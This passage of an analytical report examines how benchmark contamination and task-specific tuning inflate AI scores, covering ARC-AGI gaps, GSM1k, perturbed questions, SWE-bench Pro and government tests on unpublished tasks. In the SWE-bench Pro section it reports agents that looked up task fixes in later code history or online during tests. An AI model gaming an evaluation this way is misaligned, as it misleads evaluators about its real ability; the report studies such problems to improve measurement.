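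The icecuber program can't have learned anything from the web, since it searches through combinations of hand-written operations. Its 22-point gap is nearly five standard errors, far too large for chance. Either the public puzzles were easier for it, or its author had fitted the operations to them. Greenblatt's system, which had GPT-4o write and refine many small programs for each puzzle, did equally well on both sets. A simple difference in difficulty would have affected both systems. ARC Prize listed small samples, contamination, overfitting and uncalibrated difficulty as possible causes, but said it did not know which was responsible.

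An evaluator can estimate how much the public and hidden questions differ in difficulty by giving both sets to people who have seen neither. If they score 5 points higher on the public questions, a model's 5-point gap is no sign of tuning. ARC-AGI-1 had too little human data for this. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, only two people attempted its original private puzzles, and they scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between 2 and 10 people tried each puzzle. Human testing is still an imperfect correction, because puzzles equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model.

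When outside researchers submit a system for verification, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within a set number of points of each other. Its *Official Testing Policy* sets a different limit for each version of the benchmark. The last column below shows how large a gap chance alone could produce, at the 95% level, for a system whose true score is 80% on both sets.

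| Version | Public and semi-private tasks | Allowed gap | Set expected to give the higher score | Gap possible by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 and 100 | 10 points | Public | 9 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 and 120 | 3 points | Neither | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 and 55 | 15 points | Semi-private | Up to 19 points |

The 3-point limit for ARC-AGI-2 is too strict for the number of puzzles. By this calculation, more than half of untuned systems with a true score of 80% would exceed it by chance. The formula treats each set as a random draw, so careful matching of the two sets should reduce the chance variation somewhat, but probably not enough to justify a 3-point limit.

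ARC Prize does not apply the limit to commercial models, but if it did, Anthropic's Opus 5 would fail the check at maximum effort and pass at high effort, a lower setting. The puzzle-by-puzzle results in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) show that at maximum effort the model failed 6 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for a score of 95.0%. Its semi-private score was 90.4%, a gap of 4.6 points. At high effort, it failed 11 public puzzles and the gap was 2.5 points. Both gaps are well within the range expected from chance.

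### Which ARC-AGI-3 set is harder

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's official harness. ARC Prize's semi-private score for the model was 7.8%. The 5.5-point gap is unremarkable if the public games are easier, as ARC Prize said in April 2026. But ARC Prize now calls them harder, and if that is right, an untuned model should have scored lower on them than on the semi-private games, so the gap to explain is larger than 5.5 points.

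Chance could also explain the whole gap. Each game receives a score between 0% and 100% for how efficiently the model completes its levels, so one perfect game adds 4 points to the average of the 25 public games. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* describes Sol as the first verified frontier model to solve any ARC-AGI-3 game. With so few successes, one or two games could produce the gap. Its standard error could be as high as 7.7 points, so Sol's scores can't show which set is harder.

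ARC Prize doesn't explain the reversal, but the public games may have turned out to be harder for stronger models than the designers expected. In April the best models scored at most 0.5% on the semi-private games, too low to show how hard the two sets were for a capable model. The current policy mentions GPT-6 Astra, so it dates from September or later, when ARC Prize had results from much stronger models.

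Comparing Astra's own scores on the public and semi-private sets would be a good check. ARC Prize ran the model on both, but its report gives only the semi-private scores, which were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. A public score from the standard harness would be more useful, because 99.9% leaves almost no room for a higher public score. One winner of the first milestone prize in the 2026 competition also told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict a system's place on the hidden-set leaderboard.

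### Poetiq's public and verified scores

In November 2025 the startup Poetiq announced that its system had scored above the human average of 60% on ARC-AGI-2. That score came from the public set, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). ARC Prize then tested a Poetiq system on the semi-private set and verified a score of 54%, below the human average, at a cost of $30 per puzzle (Knoop, *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis*, 2025).

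The fall of at least 6 points is only about one standard error, so it is weak evidence of overfitting. Poetiq had also published results for several combinations of underlying models, so the two figures may not describe the same combination. The verified score was still impressive compared with the 24% that the winner of that year's competition reached on the fully private set, although the winner spent only $0.20 per puzzle.

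Poetiq had warned that it expected its ARC-AGI-1 scores to drop on the semi-private set, because many of the language models it builds on do much worse there than on the public set. It thought ARC-AGI-2 scores would be less affected because that benchmark's sets are better matched. It also said that it had never trained its system on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, though the developers of the underlying models might have done so. In December it reported 75% on the public set with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for under $8 per puzzle. Comparing that figure with the verified 54% would exaggerate the month's progress, because both the underlying model and the set of puzzles had changed.

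Poetiq's solver has a language model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, corrects its errors and combines the results of several attempts. Poetiq acknowledges this solver is specialized for ARC-AGI but says the broader system behind it is general. Comparing public and hidden scores can't test that claim, because a procedure designed for ARC-AGI puzzles works on hidden puzzles as well as public ones.

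### What a small gap can mean

A small gap may mean that the developer did no tuning, which is the simplest explanation, or that tuning raised both scores by similar amounts. Suppose a model would score 60% on both sets, and its developer then trains it on a million similar puzzles. If both scores rise to 80%, the gap is still zero, although 20 points of each score come from task-family tuning. The gap will also be small if the hidden questions have leaked and the model has learned both sets.

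ARC Prize tracks the gap over time and treats a narrowing one as a possible sign that the semi-private set has been exposed. But a gap measured in points also narrows as scores approach 100%. When o3 took more samples, its gap fell from 7.1 to 4.0 points while its odds ratio stayed at 1.5, and no leak could have occurred between the two results. At maximum effort, Opus 5 failed about 1.3% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles (5 of 400) and 2.5% of the semi-private ones. That gap is just over 1 point, even though the failure rate was twice as high on the hidden puzzles. With so few failures, that ratio is very uncertain, but it shows why the odds ratio is a better warning sign than the gap in points.

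A fully private set could help distinguish leakage from task-family tuning. Leaked semi-private questions would raise the semi-private score but not the fully private score, whereas practice on similar puzzles should raise both. ARC-AGI-2 has both kinds of hidden set, so the comparison is possible for models that ARC Prize can run on its own machines. Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, and sending the fully private puzzles there would make them semi-private. The cryptographic enclosure that Google DeepMind has announced is meant to solve this problem.

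The questions that models fail can also hint at whether the answers leaked. In ARC Prize's *Results*, ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score 98.5% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 set. They may all be failing the same one or two puzzles, perhaps because those puzzles are ambiguous or have a faulty answer. Models that had memorized a leaked answer key would have no particular trouble with those puzzles, so the shared score is slight evidence against that kind of leak, but it isn't evidence for or against practice on similar puzzles.

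### Hidden games unlike the public ones

Keeping a test set hidden does little to protect it if it closely resembles the public set and developers can generate millions of practice tasks. ARC Prize concluded from its first two benchmarks that designers must make hidden tasks different from anything they publish. For *ARC-AGI-3*, it left many of the hidden games' mechanics out of the public set. It also made more than four hidden games for each public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 has roughly ten public puzzles for each private one.

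To check whether two games were too similar, the designers asked whether one program could play both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games probably shared too much logic.

This design makes the hidden score more informative but the gap between public and hidden scores less so. A model that has learned only the public games should do badly on the hidden ones, but so should a model whose general skills aren't yet good enough for them. The gap therefore no longer separates the effect of exposure to the public games from the difficulty of unfamiliar material. The hidden score alone is a better guide, and it has risen quickly. Opus 5 reached 30.2% on the semi-private games in July 2026, and in November the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored between 97.7% and 100%. Changes to the harness account for part of the rise. Memorizing the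 25 public games can't explain much of the rest, because their mechanics are different.

Practice on a wide variety of puzzle games might raise a model's score even on hidden games. Guanghan Ning, who maintains a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data from the genre, though the benchmark results can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the results do not rule out broader gains in reasoning.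 Two games are too few to decide between these explanations, but the overall score on Witness suggests that scores on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games can overstate how broadly a model has improved.

### Whether secrecy keeps a benchmark useful

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend that owners hide a benchmark's content (the questions, answers and scoring rule) and publish its design, including what the benchmark measures and evidence that it does so. They base this on the SAT, the American university admissions test, whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades.

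Their case for secrecy draws on economic models in which one party sets a test and another decides how to prepare for it. In many of these models, uncertainty about the test discourages narrow preparation, because the party preparing can't tell what will help. Their case for openness is about trust, since a company that owns a secret benchmark may also sell services to the developers it ranks, and outsiders can't check whether it has favoured its customers. OpenAI's undisclosed ownership of FrontierMath problems raised a similar worry.

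ARC Prize follows much of this advice. It publishes its testing rules and keeps most of its newest games hidden. Its contradictory descriptions of the ARC-AGI-3 sets show why the design needs to account for differences in difficulty between public and hidden questions. A benchmark owner can publish the average human score on each set without revealing any questions, and outsiders can then adjust the score gap for difficulty.

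*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) concludes that hiding test data does not appear to prevent saturation, the point at which the best models' scores are too close to tell apart. The researchers examined 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they divided the difference between the first and fifth models' scores by its standard error, using the same kind of formula as for the public-hidden gap. They then converted the result, *R*, into an index equal to exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the top scores converge. The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the benchmarks and did not differ meaningfully between public and private ones.

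The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because 56 of the benchmarks were public and only 4 were private. On a simple count, if private benchmarks saturated at the same rate as the whole sample, there would be a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated. Even that result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The study does not show that private benchmarks last longer, but it had little chance of detecting a difference if there is one.

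The index also depends on an unusual choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who replace the number of questions in the standard error with its square root so that very large benchmarks do not dominate. The mathematics test MATH-500, for example, counts as having about 22 questions instead of 500. Its top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92, or "very high" saturation. With all 500 questions counted, the index would be about 0.14, or "low". When the researchers tested this choice across the whole sample, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their ranking changed little. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is therefore much less secure than the ranking.

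Saturation is also a different problem from inflated scores. The researchers point out that a private benchmark can saturate because models have mastered its task. A public benchmark can be contaminated and still separate models if some have absorbed more of it than others. The study is relevant to how long a hidden set remains useful for ranking the best models, but it does not measure how much of any score comes from tuning.

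### Testing without handing over the questions

Testing a model that runs on its developer's servers requires sending it the full text of every question, and Truong and colleagues point out that this gives the developer a chance to record the questions. ARC Prize relies on agreements that require developers to retain nothing, and it introduces a new version of its benchmark about once a year so that older questions matter less. It also leaves web search off during tests, since a model's search queries could expose the questions online.

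In June 2026 this arrangement broke down over Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic required the retention of data sent to the model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests rather than have its private questions retained. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

A company can retain questions without training on them, and it may have good reasons to keep records, such as detecting misuse. But ARC Prize would have had to trust Anthropic's internal controls for as long as the questions stayed in use. If the questions had ended up in a later training run, comparisons between Anthropic's models and other developers' would have become unreliable. The refusal also left the public without a verified ARC-AGI score for one of the strongest models available.

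The dispute eased with Anthropic's next release. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists "no data retention" among the features of Opus 5, and ARC Prize published verified results for that model on July 24, 2026, the day it was released. Results for Fable 5 took longer, and in September Willison noted that it still had no published ARC-AGI-3 result. ARC Prize now lists Fable 5 scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but none on ARC-AGI-3. Fable 5.2, released in November, has scores on all three versions, including 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's list dates each entry by the model's release, so it does not show when Fable 5 was tested. It also does not show what terms the two organizations agreed. ARC Prize may have been more willing to risk the older questions, which it had already sent to many developers, than the newest games.

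## Retesting with newly written questions

A benchmark owner has to set hidden questions aside before publishing the rest. The owners of many older benchmarks did not, but researchers can still write new questions. A model cannot have trained on questions written after its training ended, so a lower score on them may show that exposure to the old questions had raised the old score. It may also mean that the new questions are harder, or that the model's skill fails when small details change.

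### GSM1k and school arithmetic

In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems. By mid-2024 the best models scored above 95% on it, and many researchers suspected that some models had seen the test questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) investigated this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote to match GSM8K in style and difficulty.

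Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Another person then solved it without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

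The team then checked whether the new problems matched the old ones. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people with 15 minutes for each set solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. That difference is well within chance for so few people, so the new problems could still have been slightly harder. But Anthropic's Claude models did slightly better on the new problems, which would be surprising if those were much harder.

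Other models did worse on GSM1k, by up to 8 points. Nearly every model in Microsoft's Phi family and the French company Mistral's family scored lower, as did the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families to a lesser extent. For a model that scores around 80%, the gap between the two sets has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance cannot explain the largest drops. But even these models had real ability. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama model over 25 times its size.

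The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. For a model scoring 95%, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so the test could have detected a drop of 2 or 3 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models' developers may have filtered their data better, or that the models could solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A model that can solve 96% of the problems without having seen them gains at most 4 points by memorizing them all. The small drops therefore show that exposure added little to the leading models' scores, but their training data may still have contained test problems.

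To find out whether memorization caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how much probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test, since models tend to assign more probability to text they have trained on. Models that assigned the test text more probability also tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the correlation itself 0.6.) But Math-Shepherd, a Mistral-based model trained on synthetic data about reasoning steps, had one of the largest drops even though it assigned the test text relatively low probability. The Llemma models assigned it high probability and had almost no drop, although their developers had reported a few GSM8K examples in their training data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that some developers may have trained on similar problems, or picked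 the version of a model that did best on GSM8K, without training on the test.

These results date from 2024, and the models tested have long since been replaced. The team also promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, so later models may have seen it. Even with new questions and current models, the drop in score, like the public-hidden gap, would not reveal task-family tuning, because that raises both scores.

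### Changing the numbers or the facts

Altering an existing question takes less work than writing a new one. In one GSM8K problem, James sends a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 624. If the letters have 4 pages, the answer becomes 832. A model that still answers 624 has probably recalled the old solution, so its wrong answer is more informative than its lower score. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization as nearly exact recall that typically succeeds only when the wording has changed very little, which explains why the method works.

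*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses this design on MGSM, a multilingual set of school arithmetic problems. The researchers select problems that a model gets right at least once in ten attempts without writing out any reasoning. They then make two versions of each problem, one with a single number changed and one reworded without changing its meaning. The reworded version controls for luck in the selection. A problem that the model solves only one time in ten can be selected by luck and then fail on a retest, even if unchanged. Such luck lowers the scores on both versions, so an extra drop on the version with the changed number is better evidence of memorization.

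Changing a number can also make a problem harder. Sharing 24 sweets among 6 children is simple division, but sharing them among 7 leaves a remainder. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) objects that new values alter a problem's mathematical constraints. *ReverseMath* (2026) makes a larger change by giving the original answer and hiding one of the original numbers. In James's case, the model would be told that he writes 624 pages a year and have to work out the length of each letter. A model could fail this because it had memorized the original, or because it had practised only in the usual direction. The second failure is a sign of brittle skill and can occur without contamination.

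*MemoReason* (2026) tested nine models on questions about documents in which fictitious people, places or other entities had replaced the real ones. Some replacements changed the correct answer and others did not. When the answer changed, all nine models did significantly worse on questions that required reasoning. The significant drops were around 10% on questions that required an inference, 4.7% to 7.2% on arithmetic (for six models), and 4.4% to 15.6% on questions about time (for five).

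When the answer stayed the same, the results ranged from a 6.0-point fall to a 1.5-point rise, and only three of the nine models did significantly worse. If the fictitious documents were simply harder to follow, scores should have fallen in both conditions. A remembered fact misleads a model only when the answer has changed, so the models seem to have relied partly on memory even though the document contained what they needed. They may have remembered ordinary knowledge about the world, so a benchmark built on real documents can overstate how well a model reasons from a text even if no test question has leaked.

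### Questions dated after training

New competitions and new software bugs regularly supply questions that nobody wrote for a benchmark. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven mathematics competitions held in 2025. It found that the models' mathematical ability had improved substantially and confirmed that contamination had affected earlier benchmarks. LiveCodeBench does the same with programming contests.

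*SWE-rebench* (2025) applies this method to software maintenance. Its software continually collects new issues (bug reports or requests for changes) from GitHub, along with the code that resolved them. The team runs every model itself, with the same simple harness and prompts, and flags any result that includes issues created before the model's release. The release date is a more cautious threshold than the developer's announced training cutoff, because developers may add newer data in later stages of training.

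Dates also allow a before-and-after comparison. If a model does much better on problems from before its training cutoff than on later ones, the earlier ones may have been in its training data. But the later problems may also be harder. Testing an older model, whose training ended before any of the problems appeared, can correct for this. Suppose a new model scores 70% on the earlier problems and 55% on the later ones, while the older model falls from 40% to 30%. Neither group could have been in the older model's training data, so its 10-point drop estimates the difference in difficulty. That leaves only about 5 points of the new model's 15-point drop for exposure to explain. The correction is rough, since harder problems may not lower a strong model's score and a weak model's score by the same number of points.

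Small competitions make the comparison less precise. MathArena's seven competitions averaged 23 problems each. If a model's true score is 80% on two competitions of that size, the difference between its measured scores has a standard error of about 12 points, so even a 20-point drop could be due to chance. Combining competitions reduces this error but mixes contests of different difficulty.

New questions soon stop being new. Any model that finished training in late 2026 may have seen the 2025 competitions. Many of these problems have also become too easy to be informative. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used three sets of problems based on competitions from 2024 and 2025, and all five models listed score between 95% and 100% on each set. Software tasks are still hard enough, but *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) notes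 that their supply depends on the pace of software development and the cost of writing and checking tasks. It proposes generating new tasks by learning from past bug fixes.

### SWE-bench Pro and private code

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that developers replace SWE-bench Verified, then a standard test of fixing software, with SWE-bench Pro. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) divided its 1,865 tasks into three sets by where the code came from. The public set has 731 tasks from open-source projects whose licences, they hoped, would discourage companies from training on the code. The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases bought from startups. The held-out set has 858 tasks from other open-source projects and is reserved for detecting overfitting later.

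The data company Scale AI created the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark and publishes scores on its public and commercial sets. The paper *SWE-Bench Pro* reports both scores for Anthropic's Opus 4.1. Wombatech, a website that copied the leaderboards in June 2026, lists both for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Morph, a software vendor, lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as the highest scorer on each set in October.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap (points) | Standard error |
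|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 23.4% | 22.5 | 3.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | 3.5 |

The gaps for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 are within the range expected from chance. Muse Spark's gap is larger than that, but nobody matched the two sets for difficulty, and Deng and colleagues attribute the lower commercial scores to the difficulty of business code.

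A change of setup may account for much of Opus 4.5's fall, which makes it weaker evidence of exposure than it looks. Scale AI first reported a public score of 23.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5, whereas the table by Deng and colleagues gives 41.8% on the same set. Scale AI seems to have rerun the public set with a more favourable setup and kept the older commercial scores. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 scores 42.7% in the same public table but 9.1% in the commercial one, an implausible gap for a model that ranks close to GPT-5 on the public set. The scores for Opus 4.5 may have the same problem, since its successor shows no such fall.

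An agent can also look up an answer during the test. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, describes agents that found the fix for a SWE-bench Verified task in the later history of the code, and warns that agents with internet access may find solutions on sites that host a benchmark. The startups' private code gives agents fewer chances to do this. A model could therefore score lower on private tasks because it cheated on the public ones, even if it had memorized nothing in training.

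The 858 held-out tasks would give a cleaner comparison, because Deng and colleagues chose them to mirror the public set. For a model that scores about 60% on both, the gap between the two scores would have a standard error of only 2.5 points. Deng and colleagues reported no scores on the held-out tasks, so there is no evidence yet from the part of the benchmark best suited to detecting overfitting.

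OpenAI audited the public set in 2026, judged 30% of the tasks to be broken, and withdrew its recommendation. It also noted that the best public score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That rise overstates the models' progress, because the first figure came from Scale AI's harness, while the second matches the score Anthropic reported for Fable 5 using its own harness. In September Scale AI released a second version with 642 validated public tasks. According to Morph, neither of Scale AI's leaderboards listed Opus 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra as of late October, so they cannot be used to check those models' self-reported coding scores.

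Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports another test on private company code, in which Fable 5.1 leads with 38.8%. The test has no comparable public questions, so a low score shows only that the work is hard. It also has only ten tasks, so the score has a standard error of up to 15 points for a new sample of tasks, even though each model attempted every task several times.

### Government tests with unpublished tasks

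CAISI compares developers' claims with its own results, some from tasks it has never published. In April, CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported scores level with those of leading American models released about two months earlier, but in CAISI's tests the model was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to produce this result.

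CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond, the public science test discussed earlier. There, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting command-line programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

Tuning V4 Pro to public benchmarks would produce this pattern, but the choice of benchmarks explains some of it. V4 Pro also scored lower than Opus 4.6 (32% versus 46%) on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges that is public but did not appear in DeepSeek's report. The model may be weaker at the kinds of task that DeepSeek left out. Scores near 90% on the science test also leave little room for a better model to score higher.

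The Chinese company Z.ai rated the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI examined the model in July and reported that it did significantly worse on PortBench than even the older Opus 4.6. The table shows CAISI's own results on PortBench and on the public SWE-bench Verified, with standard errors.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (unpublished) |
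|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 41.7 ± 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 43.8 ± 5.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |

GLM-5.2's 34-point drop from the public SWE-bench to PortBench does not by itself show that it was tuned to SWE-bench, because fixing a fault and rewriting a whole program are different tasks. Comparing it with other models is more informative, but the result depends on the model chosen. Opus 4.8's odds of success are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, which gives no sign of tuning. GPT-5.5's odds are only 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench but 5 times on PortBench, which could mean that GLM-5.2 was tuned to SWE-bench. But the same reasoning would also suggest that Opus 4.8 was tuned, since it beats GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench and trails it by 17 points on PortBench. GPT-5.5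 may simply be unusually good at rewriting programs.

Z.ai's claim looks overstated even without PortBench, since GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified when CAISI ran both models. CAISI notes that its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because its setup differs, so Z.ai's harness may explain some of the disagreement.

PortBench's questions are also better hidden from Chinese developers than from OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled, where their developers could not see the questions. It reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, which makes the test semi-private for them. There is no sign that either company used the questions, but a leak would favour American models. NIST's page for the renamed centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence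 (CAISSI)*, says the centre's tasks include evaluating "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. Outsiders therefore have reason to want an independent check of PortBench, but they cannot make one while the tasks are secret.

The centre's more recent assessments provide less evidence about tuning. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) covers hacking ability, as does the September assessment of GLM-5.3 described in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The GLM-5.2 report is therefore still the centre's most recent broad comparison of a developer's coding claim with results on unpublished tasks.

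## Narrow solvers as a control

Because neither hidden nor newly written questions can reveal task-family tuning, researchers can study it more directly by building a system that is good at only one kind of task and seeing how high it scores on the benchmark. This narrow solver serves as a control. If it scores 40%, then a score of 40% on that benchmark is, by itself, weak evidence that any other system has broad ability.

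### The argument as a likelihood ratio

Suppose a model scores at least *X* on a benchmark. The strength of that result as evidence is the likelihood ratio

P(score ≥ *X* | broad ability) / P(score ≥ *X* | tuning alone)

After seeing the score, a reader should multiply their earlier odds of broad ability by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The denominator is the probability that tuning alone can reach *X* multiplied by the probability that the developer tuned heavily enough to reach it. A narrow solver's success raises only the first probability.

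The numbers in this example are invented. A reader gives a new model a 50% chance of having broad ability, and thinks a broadly able model would have a 60% chance of scoring at least 40%. Nobody has yet built a good narrow solver, so the reader puts the chance that tuning alone could reach 40% at only 10%, and the chance that the developer tuned that heavily at 50%. Multiplying these gives a model without broad ability a 5% chance of scoring at least 40%. Such a score is therefore 12 times as likely from a broadly able model, and seeing it raises the probability of broad ability from 50% to 92%.

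Then someone releases a narrow solver that scores 40%. The reader now knows that tuning can reach that score, so the denominator rises to 50%, the ratio falls to 1.2, and the probability of broad ability is only 55%. If the developer then gives good evidence that it did little training on such tasks, the reader might lower their estimate of the chance of heavy tuning to 10%. The ratio then rises to 6 and the probability to 86%, although the model's score has not changed.

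Real models usually have both some broad ability and some benchmark-specific tuning. A narrow solver is therefore often more useful for estimating how much of a score tuning could explain than for choosing between the two hypotheses.

### Program search and small networks on ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI puzzles have the longest record of this kind. In 2020 the competition site Kaggle ran the first formal contest, which drew 913 teams. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the program icecuber won by solving about 20% of the private puzzles. It used brute-force search to find operations that reproduced each puzzle's worked examples, and it could do only grid puzzles. ARC Prize gives GPT-3, the best-known language model of that year, a score of 0%.

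Four years later, the leading language models still had not outscored icecuber on the semi-private puzzles. They could do many things that icecuber could not, but their ARC-AGI scores did not reflect this.

Narrow solvers improved sharply in 2024 through test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights on a puzzle's worked examples before answering. The best competition entry that year scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports 47.5% on the semi-private puzzles for a joint MIT and Cornell entry, which was also trained on 400,000 synthetic puzzles.

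On the same 100 semi-private puzzles, the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o3 scored 28 points above the MIT–Cornell entry, a gap of more than four standard errors. The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53%, about the same as the best competition entry. There was plenty of other evidence that the released o3 had broad ability, but its ARC-AGI-1 score added little to that evidence.

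NVIDIA's NVARC team won the 2025 competition with 24% on the fully private ARC-AGI-2 set. It combined its synthetic puzzles with test-time training of a 4-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. Knoop reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% on the semi-private set, at $2.20 per puzzle, by the time ARC Prize announced the results. The 13.6-point gap is about 2.3 standard errors, so the general model was probably better, though it cost eleven times as much to run.

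| Date | Benchmark | Specialized system | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | icecuber, about 20% | GPT-3, 0% |
| Mid-2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | icecuber, 17% | Claude 3.5, 14% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | MIT–Cornell, 47.5% | o3, 75.7% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, 24.0% | Opus 4.5, 37.6% |

NVARC's model had some general pretraining, so it is not a purely narrow solver. Two other systems come closer. CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle's examples. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles with 76,000 parameters, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card. AlexNot has no neural network. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that its search for short programs solved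 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each.

CompressARC complicates the link between narrowness and tuning. It was trained only on the puzzle it was solving, so training on other puzzles cannot explain its 20% score, although its designers fitted its structure to coloured grids. By Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, a system that learns a puzzle from three examples is doing roughly what the test was meant to measure, but CompressARC can do this in only one format.

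### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 a very small model attracted wide attention by outscoring large ones on ARC-AGI-1. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, reported that their 27-million-parameter network, HRM, solved 40.3% of the public evaluation puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. They described HRM as a potential "transformative advancement toward universal computation and general-purpose reasoning systems".

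HRM has two connected modules, one updating slowly and the other quickly, which together refine a draft answer over several rounds. Wang and colleagues did not train it on language. They used 400 public training puzzles, 160 puzzles from a similar collection called ConceptARC, and the worked examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles they would test it on. They turned each puzzle into as many as 1,000 variants by rotating, flipping, shifting and recolouring the grids. The training data did not include the answers to the test grids, so training on the worked examples was not contamination in the usual sense.

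HRM receives only one grid and an identification code for the puzzle, whereas a person or a language model is given the puzzle's examples and test grid together. HRM must have learned during training which rule goes with that code, so it cannot attempt a new puzzle until someone has trained it on that puzzle's examples. At test time it answers variants of the puzzle, converts the answers back to the original layout, and submits the two most common.

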